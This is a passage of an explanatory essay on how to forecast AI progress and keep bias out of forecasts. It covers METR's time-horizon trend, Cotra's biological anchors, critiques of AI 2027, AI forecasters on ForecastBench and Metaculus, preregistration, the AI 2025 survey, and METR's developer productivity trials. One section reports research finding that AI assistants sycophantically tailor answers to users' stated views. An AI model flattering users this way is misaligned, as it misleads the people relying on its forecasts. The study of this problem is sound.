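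The figure of seven depends on the fit. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten. The data cover only 13 models, most of which came out before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also mentions a worry that OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Such a change could distort the earlier part of the curve, though he doubts that the curve's overall shape is an artefact.

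Forecasters also can't tell from a steeper line how long it will stay steep. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed for two years to scale up pretraining, so when it succeeded, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once. If this explains the sharp fall, the fall should slow once the company has worked through that backlog. People who expect AI to speed up its own development can read the same points as the start of that process. A few more models would help to decide between these readings, because gains from a backlog would run out.

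Other measures of the same period look different. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own capability index shows a break in early 2026. Anthropic's loss, it adds, seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. One reason may be that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and writing code, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model could do far more. At the end of 2025, a forecaster who extrapolated only from loss would have thought progress had nearly stopped.

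### Models built from many judgements

A formal model can combine several trends and makes its assumptions visible, but it also requires someone to choose more numbers. Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, a 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, estimated when somebody could afford to train an AI system that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Its inputs were estimates of how much computation the training would take, how fast better software would reduce that amount, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would be willing to spend. From these, Cotra calculated the probability for each year that the training would be affordable.

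For the first step, Cotra used comparisons with biology. If training an AI takes as much computation as a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, it needs about 10^24 operations. If it takes as much as all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history performed, it needs about 10^41, a hundred thousand trillion times more. Cotra put most of her weight on estimates in between, based on artificial neural networks with roughly the power of a brain. She made clear that the weights were her own judgement. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

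The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that biology is a poor guide to how much computation a quite different design would need. He also recalled an old joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away, as Cotra's model did in 2020. With so many adjustable numbers, a modeller can always find one that deserves a second look, and she is more likely to check when the result looks strange than when it looks sensible. The thirty-year result doesn't show that Cotra steered her model to a respectable answer.

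Software progress shows how much a single input can affect a forecast. Cotra assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as software improved. Epoch AI thinks that it now falls several-fold each year, but adds that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten. Over fifteen years, halving the requirement every three years would reduce it 32-fold, while cutting it to a third every year would reduce it about 14 million-fold.

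The timeline model behind *AI 2027* used METR's trend as one of its starting points. It forecast when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the programming work of the best engineers at a leading company, but faster and more cheaply. The model gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years.

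In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist who blogs as titotal criticised the choice of an accelerating curve. On such a curve, the starting point and the target have little effect on the forecast date. If the first doubling takes five months, a thousand-fold increase in the horizon takes about 33 months and a million-fold increase about 44. If every doubling took five months, they would take 50 and 100 months. Much of the early date therefore came from the choice of curve, and titotal found hardly any evidence in the data for an accelerating one.

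Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of titotal's criticisms and changed the model, but he defended the idea of acceleration. He and his colleagues argued that a person who can do a one-year project can usually do a two-year project, so later doublings should need fewer new skills than earlier ones. They also argued that an AI that could do everything people can do would have an infinite horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches. These are reasons to expect some acceleration at some point, but they don't show that it has begun or that the right figure is 10%.

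In December 2025 the authors published a new model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. They said the date moved mostly because they now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. They deserve credit for publishing their assumptions, since titotal could not have tested them otherwise. But readers who planned around the first model relied on an estimate that the authors soon replaced.

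*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with what OpenAI and Google report about AI in their own research. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolating METR's trend gives a length 33 times what OpenAI reports and 41 times what Google reports. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives a length more than 110 times what either company reports. Part of the gap arises because METR's tasks are tidier than real research. The trend may be sound for tidy tasks, and the mistake may be assuming that it also applies to real research.

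Two of the authors, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo, have still forecast AI progress fairly well. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that they came 16th and 41st out of 413 in a survey on what AI would achieve during 2025. Both did worst on a benchmark of AI research tasks, where they expected faster progress than happened. Overall, though, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later.

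### How well do AI systems forecast?

A language model can read the news, look up base rates, fit a trend and give a probability within minutes. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes the main test of whether models do this as well as people. Every two weeks, an automated system draws 1,000 questions from prediction markets, forecasting sites and public data series, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. In the first round, members of the public and superforecasters also answered 200 of the questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model, which did about as well as the public.

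The gap then closed quickly. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark. The institute drew a straight line through the models' scores and predicted that they would catch up in late 2026. In July 2026 its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, the best of them from a company called Cassi AI, had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The simple trend line was nearly right, though it predicted parity slightly too late.

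Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a separate contest between its professional forecasters and AI "bots". *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the score of a team of the best bots against the professionals in each round. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Round | Bots' score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
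| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer tournament in late August. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

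Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench is unfair to human forecasters because it compares this year's AI models with people who answered once, in 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update. The two groups have answered different questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for difficulty, and it concedes that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. But the comparison is also unfair to the models in one respect. A reader of the institute's October 2025 post pointed out that it set a single model against the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which usually beats most of the crowd's members.

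Good Judgment's other complaint, that ForecastBench shows the models the current market price on some questions, matters more to whether they can replace human judgement. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. A model that copies a price repeats the traders' judgement. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 leaderboard entries with a forecaster who simply repeats the price and found that none did better, after allowing for the number of comparisons. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest to doing so. So on these questions the superforecasters also failed to improve detectably on the market, and a machine that equals them may have added nothing to what traders already knew.

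Nearly everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Good Judgment would lose business if machines were as good as its forecasters, and de Neufville has been working with a company that builds AI forecasters. However, the superforecasters' predictions aren't obviously skewed towards protecting their trade. In a survey published in February 2026, their median date for AI to beat them on ForecastBench was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* explains that many of them thought the benchmark favoured machines and that losing on it wouldn't mean much.

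### Answers that leak into the test

Testing on future events is slow, so many researchers test models on questions that have already resolved. This is risky because the answers may be in the model's training text. Developers publish a "knowledge cut-off", the date at which that text ends, but Karger and colleagues note that these dates are estimates and that later training can add newer facts. If the model can search the web, an old article may contain a later correction or a link to a headline that reveals the result. Instructing a model to ignore what it has learned about the outcome doesn't reliably solve the problem.

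The choice of questions can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this can happen when a test uses only resolved questions. For example, a researcher in 2026 might include a resolved question about whether something will happen before 2040. The question can have resolved by then only if the event happened, so a model that notices the deadline can answer "yes" without knowing anything about the subject. ForecastBench avoids both problems because nobody knows the answers when the models submit their forecasts. Peirce saw the same advantage in naming the property before drawing the sample.

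### Hopes in the text and in the prompt

A language model has no financial stake in a technology and no reputation to protect, but people with such interests wrote much of its training text. If most of the text about a technology came from enthusiasts, the model's forecast may repeat their views.

Some early models were measurably biased towards predicting that events would happen. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) put 31 tournament questions to twelve models. The average forecast was significantly above 50%, although only about half of the events happened. This may have come from a tendency to answer "yes" rather than from anything like hope. Asking each question both ways, once about success and once about failure, would help to distinguish the two, because a model that merely tends to answer "yes" will overestimate both probabilities. The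 models are now several generations old and 31 questions is a small sample, so the result is weak evidence of the size of any bias in current systems.

A user's hopes can also bias an AI forecast if the question reveals them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five AI assistants tended to tailor their answers to views the user had expressed. They traced this partly to training on human ratings, since people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. An investor who asks "Fusion is finally taking off, so what are the chances of a commercial plant by 2040?" may therefore get a probability that reflects her own optimism.

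This effect is much easier to measure in a model than in a person. A researcher can put the same question to fresh copies of a model hundreds of times, randomly varying whether the user sounds hopeful, fearful or neutral. Since the copies share no memory, any consistent difference must come from the wording. Little and Nunnari needed a large group of volunteers to do something similar with people. Bias from the hopes expressed in the training text is harder to find, because nobody has a copy of the model trained on text without those hopes. The researcher would have to record which outcomes most writers wanted and check whether the model's errors lean towards them.

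AI forecasters also do less well on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they were significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones when researchers tested them about a year earlier, and that experts he spoke to thought they were still behind superforecasters. Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, since they want to know what a policy would change.

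Alexander's other exception is AI itself. He says the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. This is a little too strong, because the median forecast in the 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. He gives the example that in the summer of 2026 these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI did solve one. One miss proves little, but the 5% is close to what a careful user of base rates would have said. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven in the 26 years since the prizes began, or about 4% a year, but that rate comes entirely from years before machines could do research mathematics.

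## What does writing a forecast down in advance prevent?

The forecasters who gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026 can't say they saw it coming, because the number is on record. Someone who never wrote a number down can say so, and may even believe it, because of hindsight bias, the tendency to remember old opinions as closer to what happened than they were. Pre-registration guards against this by dating a prediction, or a plan for analysing data, before anyone can know the result, but it doesn't make the prediction less hopeful.

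### A prediction and a plan of analysis

Scientists use "preregistration" to mean both registering a prediction and registering a plan of analysis, as Ledgerwood complained in a 2018 letter, *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*. Suppose an engineer registers the prediction that her new battery will outlast the old one. A colleague instead registers a plan to charge 40 batteries of each type 2,000 times at 25°C, compare the average capacity left, and exclude only batteries with damaged terminals. He doesn't have to say which type he expects to last longer.

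The engineer's prediction can be met in many ways. If she measures capacity at three temperatures and after three numbers of charges, she has nine comparisons to choose from. If they are independent, a useless battery has a 37% chance of passing at least one at the usual 5% standard. If it does, she can truthfully report that she predicted the success. Her colleague's plan prevents this. But if he finds something surprising and comes up with a theory to explain it, his data haven't tested that theory, because he used them to build it.

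*Reply to Ledgerwood* accepts the distinction but argues that every registered prediction needs a plan for judging it. It also uses an example from basketball to defend stating the prediction in advance. A shot off the backboard is more impressive if the player calls it first, because otherwise people assume it was luck.

| Problem | Does registering the prediction prevent it? | Does registering the plan prevent it? |
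|---|---|---|
| Misremembering what one thought | Yes | No |
| Moving the goalposts | Only if the wording is precise | Yes, for the measures it covers |
| Choosing the analysis after seeing the data | No | Yes, if the plan is detailed and the researcher follows it |
| A forecast that was biased from the start | No | No |

The analysis plan for a technology forecast consists of the rules for resolving the question and the rule for scoring it. The resolution rules should specify which source determines the answer and what happens if that source disappears.

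The last row of the table matters most for removing bias. An enthusiast who writes down "90% by 2030" remains just as enthusiastic, but other people can later measure her enthusiasm if she records enough forecasts and can't discard the embarrassing ones.

### Do registered studies find fewer positive results?

The effect of these practices can be roughly tested in science, because researchers nearly always hope for a positive result, one that supports their hypothesis. If some positive results come from choosing the analysis after seeing the data, registered studies, which set out their analysis in advance, should have fewer of them.

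The strictest version is the registered report, which the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013 and over 300 journals now offer. *Practical routes to preregistration* describes how researchers send the journal their hypotheses, methods and analysis plan before collecting any data. Reviewers criticise the plan, and if the editor accepts it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. Later changes must be small and need the editor's approval.

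Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. It succeeded in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The second figure is too good to be an honest record of what psychologists try. If *t* is the share of hypotheses that are true and *w* is the chance that a study detects a true one, the expected share of positive results is

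*t* × *w* + (1 − *t*) × 0.05

Psychologists often aim for a statistical power, *w*, of 80%. Even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of these studies would succeed. If half were true, 42.5% would succeed, which is close to the figure for registered reports, although other combinations of *w* and the share of true hypotheses would give the same result.

Registration may not explain all of the difference. A registered report also prevents the journal from rejecting a study because its results are disappointing, and Scheel and colleagues name both publication bias and false positives as plausible causes. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) therefore excluded registered reports. It matched each of 193 psychology studies whose authors had only posted a plan with a similar unregistered study from the same year. The share of positive results was no lower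 in the registered studies. But their samples were larger, and larger samples detect more true effects, so a rise in true positives could have hidden a fall in false ones.

*Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) collects these results with two others, one by Schäfer and Schwarz and one by Toth and colleagues, and adds its own comparison from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic powers.

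| Comparison | Kind of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Posted plans only | about 68% | about 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Posted plans, after review | 16% | 47% |

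The parapsychology registry is unusual because its administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to almost all of them, and then publish a version that nobody can alter or withdraw. Wiseman and Watt think registration works because of this scrutiny. Similarly, *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised economics trials in leading journals and found no sign that registration alone reduced the search for significant results, though registration with a detailed analysis plan did seem to reduce it.

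None of these researchers could assign studies to registration at random, so careful people may have been more likely to register. Watt also helped to set up the registry she was evaluating. The 16% success rate is still higher than the 5% or so that honest tests should produce if psychic powers don't exist. Wiseman and Watt point out that registered experiments can still leak information to the participants or randomise badly, and that 13 of the 53 confirmatory studies had either returned no results or stopped early.

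### Researchers often depart from their plans

Registering a plan only prevents a choice if the researcher follows the plan or discloses changes to it. *Comparing dream to reality* checked 27 of the first registered studies in the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. All but two departed from them, and only one disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, either followed the plan or disclosed all the changes.

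Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity*, gathered figures from other fields. Of 92 neuroscience articles, 84% departed from their preregistered plan at least once, as did 87% of 31 trials of exercise for cancer patients. A review of 1,113 studies, mostly clinical trials, found that between 41% and 75% had changed at least one outcome measure. Many departures are sensible, for example when a planned test doesn't suit the data. A reader who sees the word "preregistered" but doesn't open the plan can't tell whether a study's departures were sensible.

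Advocates of preregistration can also get it wrong. In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that had credited preregistration and similar practices with making new findings highly replicable. According to the blogger Jessica (2024) in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, the paper described its analyses as preregistered, but those supporting the claim in its title were not.

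### Rubin against Mayo

Rubin questions the case for registration itself, which is a deeper objection than sloppy practice. The older defence of registration is that it separates planned tests from exploration of the data. More recently, Lakens and colleagues have defended it using Mayo's idea of a severe test, which is very likely to expose an error if there is one. Rubin argues that registration doesn't help anyone judge severity as the philosopher Karl Popper understood it, and that it doesn't help in Mayo's sense either once researchers are allowed to depart from their plans.

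Popper measured severity by how much more probable a hypothesis *h* makes the evidence *e* than our background knowledge *b* does alone:

severity = *p*(*e*, given *h* and *b*) / *p*(*e*, given *b*)

If a theory gives a result an 80% chance, and without the theory we would have given it 10%, the ratio is 8. That ratio doesn't depend on when the scientist thought of the theory or how many others she tried first. Popper relied on rivals to attack one another's pet theories in public, not on scientists being unbiased. Rivals can do this without knowing anyone's intentions.

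On Mayo's account, unreported tests matter. Someone who runs three independent tests at the 5% level and reports only the one that worked had a 14% chance of a false success, and a registered plan listing all three reveals this. But advocates of registration like to call it "a plan, not a prison", meaning that researchers may depart from it. Suppose a researcher plans one version of a standard test and switches to another because the two groups turn out to vary by different amounts. With other data she would have made some other reasonable change. Rubin says that nobody can count the analyses she might have used, so nobody can calculate her true error rate, and the registration adds nothing to what we could already say about severity.

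Mayo defends registration in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, an August 2026 post on her blog Error Statistics. The post doesn't mention Rubin, but she agrees that the date on a hypothesis has no value in itself. When police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, the match is still strong evidence, because an innocent person would almost certainly not have matched. Mayo once searched for a tail fin that fitted a dent in her Camaro, and so identified the kind of car that had hit it. Searching is harmless when it would very rarely turn up a false answer. When it often would, the reported error rate is wrong, and registration gives colleagues a practical way to discover this.

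Mayo also sees a tension among people who favour registration but measure evidence with a ratio like Popper's. Suppose a researcher keeps collecting data and stops as soon as the result looks good. The ratio is the same as if he had planned to stop there, though he is more likely to be misled. She asks how a critic is supposed to use the plan if it makes no difference to the measure of evidence.

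For forecasts, Mayo's side of the first argument is stronger. A pundit could make a hundred bold predictions and remind us only of the one that came true. Popper's ratio for that prediction could be enormous, but we couldn't use it to judge whether to trust the next one. His rivals can't take the other 99 into account unless there is a record of them. Rubin's second point is correct, but an error rate that nobody can calculate isn't necessarily large. In his example, the two versions of the test usually agree. A reader needs the plan to notice the switch between them and ask for both results.

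Rubin also suggests that registration can do harm by committing researchers to a plan and making them less willing to hear criticism of it. A published forecast is also a prior commitment, so it creates the same risk. A lucky guess may also earn credit that belongs to a good theory. In an earlier post on Error Statistics, Mayo worries that stating a hypothesis in advance can drive a researcher to construct data that fit it. When an organiser of a pre-registration prize wrote to her, she asked why the entrants shouldn't "go blind as well".

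### The AI 2025 survey

The clearest example for AI is a survey that the website AI Digest ran with researchers from the AI Futures Project. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the questions, which 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. For each question, the organisers named a measure, set a deadline of the end of 2025, and gave the latest figures they had. Epoch AI helped write up the results.

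The respondents were volunteers, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, and were not a representative sample. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10%.

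| Measure | Figure when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks (1 = expert's reference solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
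| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% |

Annualised revenue is one month's revenue times twelve. Some rows have two starting figures because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. Before the announcement, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30 points below the eventual score, and o3 passed that forecast before the end of 2024. After the announcement, the median was about 10 points too high. Without dated answers, many of the early respondents would probably remember having expected about 40%.

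The benchmark forecasts were good overall, with one large miss on Cybench. Some respondents reasoned that companies would not want to advertise a model's skill at hacking. They may also have started from too low a score, because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained the answer, which is much better than Carlini's readers seem to have done, but only 58% contained the revenue figure. People who volunteer a range may be more careful than those who don't.

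The error on public concern went the other way. Wishful thinking could explain it, since people who fear AI may want the public to share their fear. It could equally come from spending all day with others who talk about AI. The organisers asked participants about timelines and risk but not about which outcomes they hoped for, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

The survey also could not settle the argument about timelines. On the benchmarks, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 averaged −0.014, and those who expected them later averaged 0.059, where higher is better. A gap that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The early group did forecast faster progress on benchmarks, but Epoch AI notes that some people with long timelines expect the same scores and think they mean less. Two people can therefore register the same forecast for every benchmark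 and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive.

### When the question changes after the forecast

The survey also asked whether OpenAI, under its 2023 safety framework, would raise the danger level it assigned to its models in four categories. OpenAI replaced that framework in April 2025. The new one doesn't track persuasion, and it tracks chemical and biological danger differently.

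| Category | Median probability of a higher level | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | 40% | None, category removed |

Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May 2025 that the chemical and biological question and the persuasion question would both resolve as ambiguous. The chemical and biological question instead resolved as "yes", because a later model seemed to meet the old standard. Including it raises the Brier score of the median forecasts from 0.14 to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The persuasion question could also have changed the score, to 0.23 if the old framework had survived and the level had stayed the same, or to 0.28 if the level had risen.

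Nothing suggests that the organisers cheated, but they had to make the decision after seeing the forecasts. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of it, kept his name off the public leaderboard for that reason, according to the AI Futures Project. A rule written in 2024 for what to do if OpenAI dropped a category would have been better protection.

The revenue question had a different fault. Its starting figure was too low, so scoring it as written makes forecasters look worse at judging growth than they were. The $4.7 billion figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the three companies' actual total was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected growth of about 3.4 times. The same growth from the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of roughly $22 billion and removed about 40% of the error. The rest of the error came from failing to foresee that revenue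 would grow 4.8 times in a year.

Several benchmarks also changed, which registration couldn't prevent because it fixed only the wording of each question. The final RE-Bench score covers five of the original seven tasks, and OSWorld changed most of its tasks in July 2025.

### Grading one's own forecasts

Cotra, who came third in the survey, reviewed her answers in January 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had somewhat overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated revenue, which she had forecast at about $17 billion. The usual complaint is that forecasters do the opposite, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating usefulness. She felt she had made that mistake in earlier years, but she couldn't check because she had registered no clear predictions then.

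At first she thought she had an excuse on revenue. She had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come out very close to $17 billion. Then she realised she must have got her number by multiplying the survey's annualised starting figure by the growth she expected. Her misreading had therefore made no difference, and the close match was a coincidence. Without the survey's figures in front of her, she could easily have counted the forecast as a success.

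In the same post she recorded forecasts for the end of 2026. Her median for the three companies' annualised revenue was $110 billion. She gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully automate AI research and a 0.5% chance of an unrecoverable loss of control. She also listed five things AI would probably be able to do and five it probably wouldn't, and expected to be right about four in each group. The second five included writing, from scratch, a paper that could get into a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science.

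By the summer AI was proving dozens of theorems, and she decided that this forecast had failed. But when she scored all ten of these forecasts five months early, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she said the case was more ambiguous than she had assumed. The wording is much more open to interpretation than that of her revenue forecast, because "from scratch" might or might not allow a person to choose the problem, and judging what "could get published" requires guessing what editors would accept.

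Forecasters who publish a detailed scenario can grade it in a similar way. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was still only 80.9% in December. Because they had written down numbers, the forecasters could calculate that, if the slower pace continued, the scenario's rapid takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff.

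A long record of forecasts can still be hard to interpret if it contains no probabilities. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a 48% success rate, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Half credit matters more for the latest ten predictions, where two hits and five partial hits give either 20% or 45%. The report advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. It also says that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because it deliberately chooses unlikely events. Without stated probabilities, though, readers can't tell whether 48% is good. It would show that the forecasts were too cautious if each event had been given a 30% chance, but badly overconfident if each had been given 80%.

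They say, as forecasters of technology often do, that their misses were mostly wrong about timing rather than direction. A written deadline stops forecasters from counting such misses as successes. They accept that a prediction that came true two years late was a miss.

### Bets

A public bet is a prediction registered in advance against someone who disagrees. Both sides have to agree on the wording, which tends to expose vagueness early, and the loser pays. The best-known bet on AI, between Kurzweil and Kapor, is over whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, so it can't yet count as a win for Kapor, the sceptic.

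Bets on the arrival of human-level AI are harder to arrange, because someone who thinks that AI will soon make money worthless, or kill everyone, gains nothing from winning a bet afterwards. The sceptic therefore has to pay first, and the believer pays him back later if the world is still normal. A reader commenting on Cotra's January post offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, and asked for terms that would suit both him and Cotra, given that he could invest his money and she could take out a loan.

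Suppose he gives her $1,000 now and she agrees to repay him in six years. If he could earn 7% a year elsewhere, he will want at least $1,500 back. If she could borrow from a bank at 10%, she won't promise him more than about $1,770, since she would expect never to have to repay the bank either. Any repayment between those amounts is better for her than the bank's terms, whatever she believes about AI. He needs to be fairly sure that the world will stay normal, so we could infer something about his confidence from the deal, but almost nothing about hers.

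## How can evaluators keep their expectations out of tests of AI systems?

Writing a forecast down in advance is little protection if the test that later settles it is biased. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) explains that an AI system's score depends on the version of the benchmark, the instructions and tools the system gets, the computing budget and the judge, as well as on the system itself. Someone has to choose all of these test conditions, and also which people to compare the system with and which results to publish. An evaluator who expects a particular answer can bias any of these choices towards it without noticing.

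### Programmers who thought AI had sped them up

People can keep a wrong expectation about AI even while they use it every day. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run for METR with 16 programmers. They had an average of five years' experience on their open-source projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

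Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After these forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI on each job. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models of the time. The programmers recorded their screens and reported their own hours. They finished 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without.

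Becker and colleagues also asked outside experts to predict the result, and paid them more for better predictions.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, predicting | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, predicting | 38% less |
| The programmers, before the work | 24% less |
| The programmers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured in the trial | 19% more |

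The programmers could tell long jobs from short ones. Their forecasts for jobs with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. But they thought AI would make them faster when it made them slower, and months of experience hardly changed their minds. Expectation alone may explain this, though some programmers said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work. A programmer does each job only once, with or without AI, so she never sees how long it would have taken the other way.

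Unlike Peirce and Jastrow's experiment with weights, the trial wasn't blinded, because people know when they're using an AI tool. The programmers could have skewed the hours they reported. But they believed AI was helping, so any skew would probably have made work with AI look faster, and the trial found that it was slower.

The forecasts also helped to correct for chance differences between the jobs randomly assigned to be done with AI and those done without it. The average job with AI took 34% longer than the average job without it, but before the programmers knew which jobs would use AI, they had expected those jobs to be slightly harder. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

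Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible causes and found evidence for five. Four were that the programmers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its code was unreliable, so programmers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions. The fifth was over-optimism, since people who expect a tool to help will use it on jobs where it doesn't. Most of these causes apply less to someone starting a small new program, and Becker and colleagues warned readers not to generalise to other kinds of work or to later AI systems.

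### When people withhold the tasks that AI does best

METR measured the 19% slowdown in the first half of 2025. METR (2026) thinks that programmers were probably benefiting more from AI by early 2026, but it could not determine how much more when it tried to repeat the trial. The new trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

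METR calls these data unreliable, mainly because the programmers now expected so much from AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours alone and two with AI. Other programmers declined to take part at all, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

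Withholding tasks from a trial can hide much of a real effect. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time on five of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves 25% of her time overall, but if she withholds three of the five tasks it speeds up, the trial will find a saving of only 14%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tried to allow for the missing tasks and people, and found a speed-up of about 20%. It used values chosen to favour a large effect, so the 20% figure isn't a best guess either.

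Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but brings back the problem that the first trial exposed. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in spring 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked about the value of their work, which needn't rise as much as speed, respondents gave median estimates between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or the trial may have led them to expect too little.

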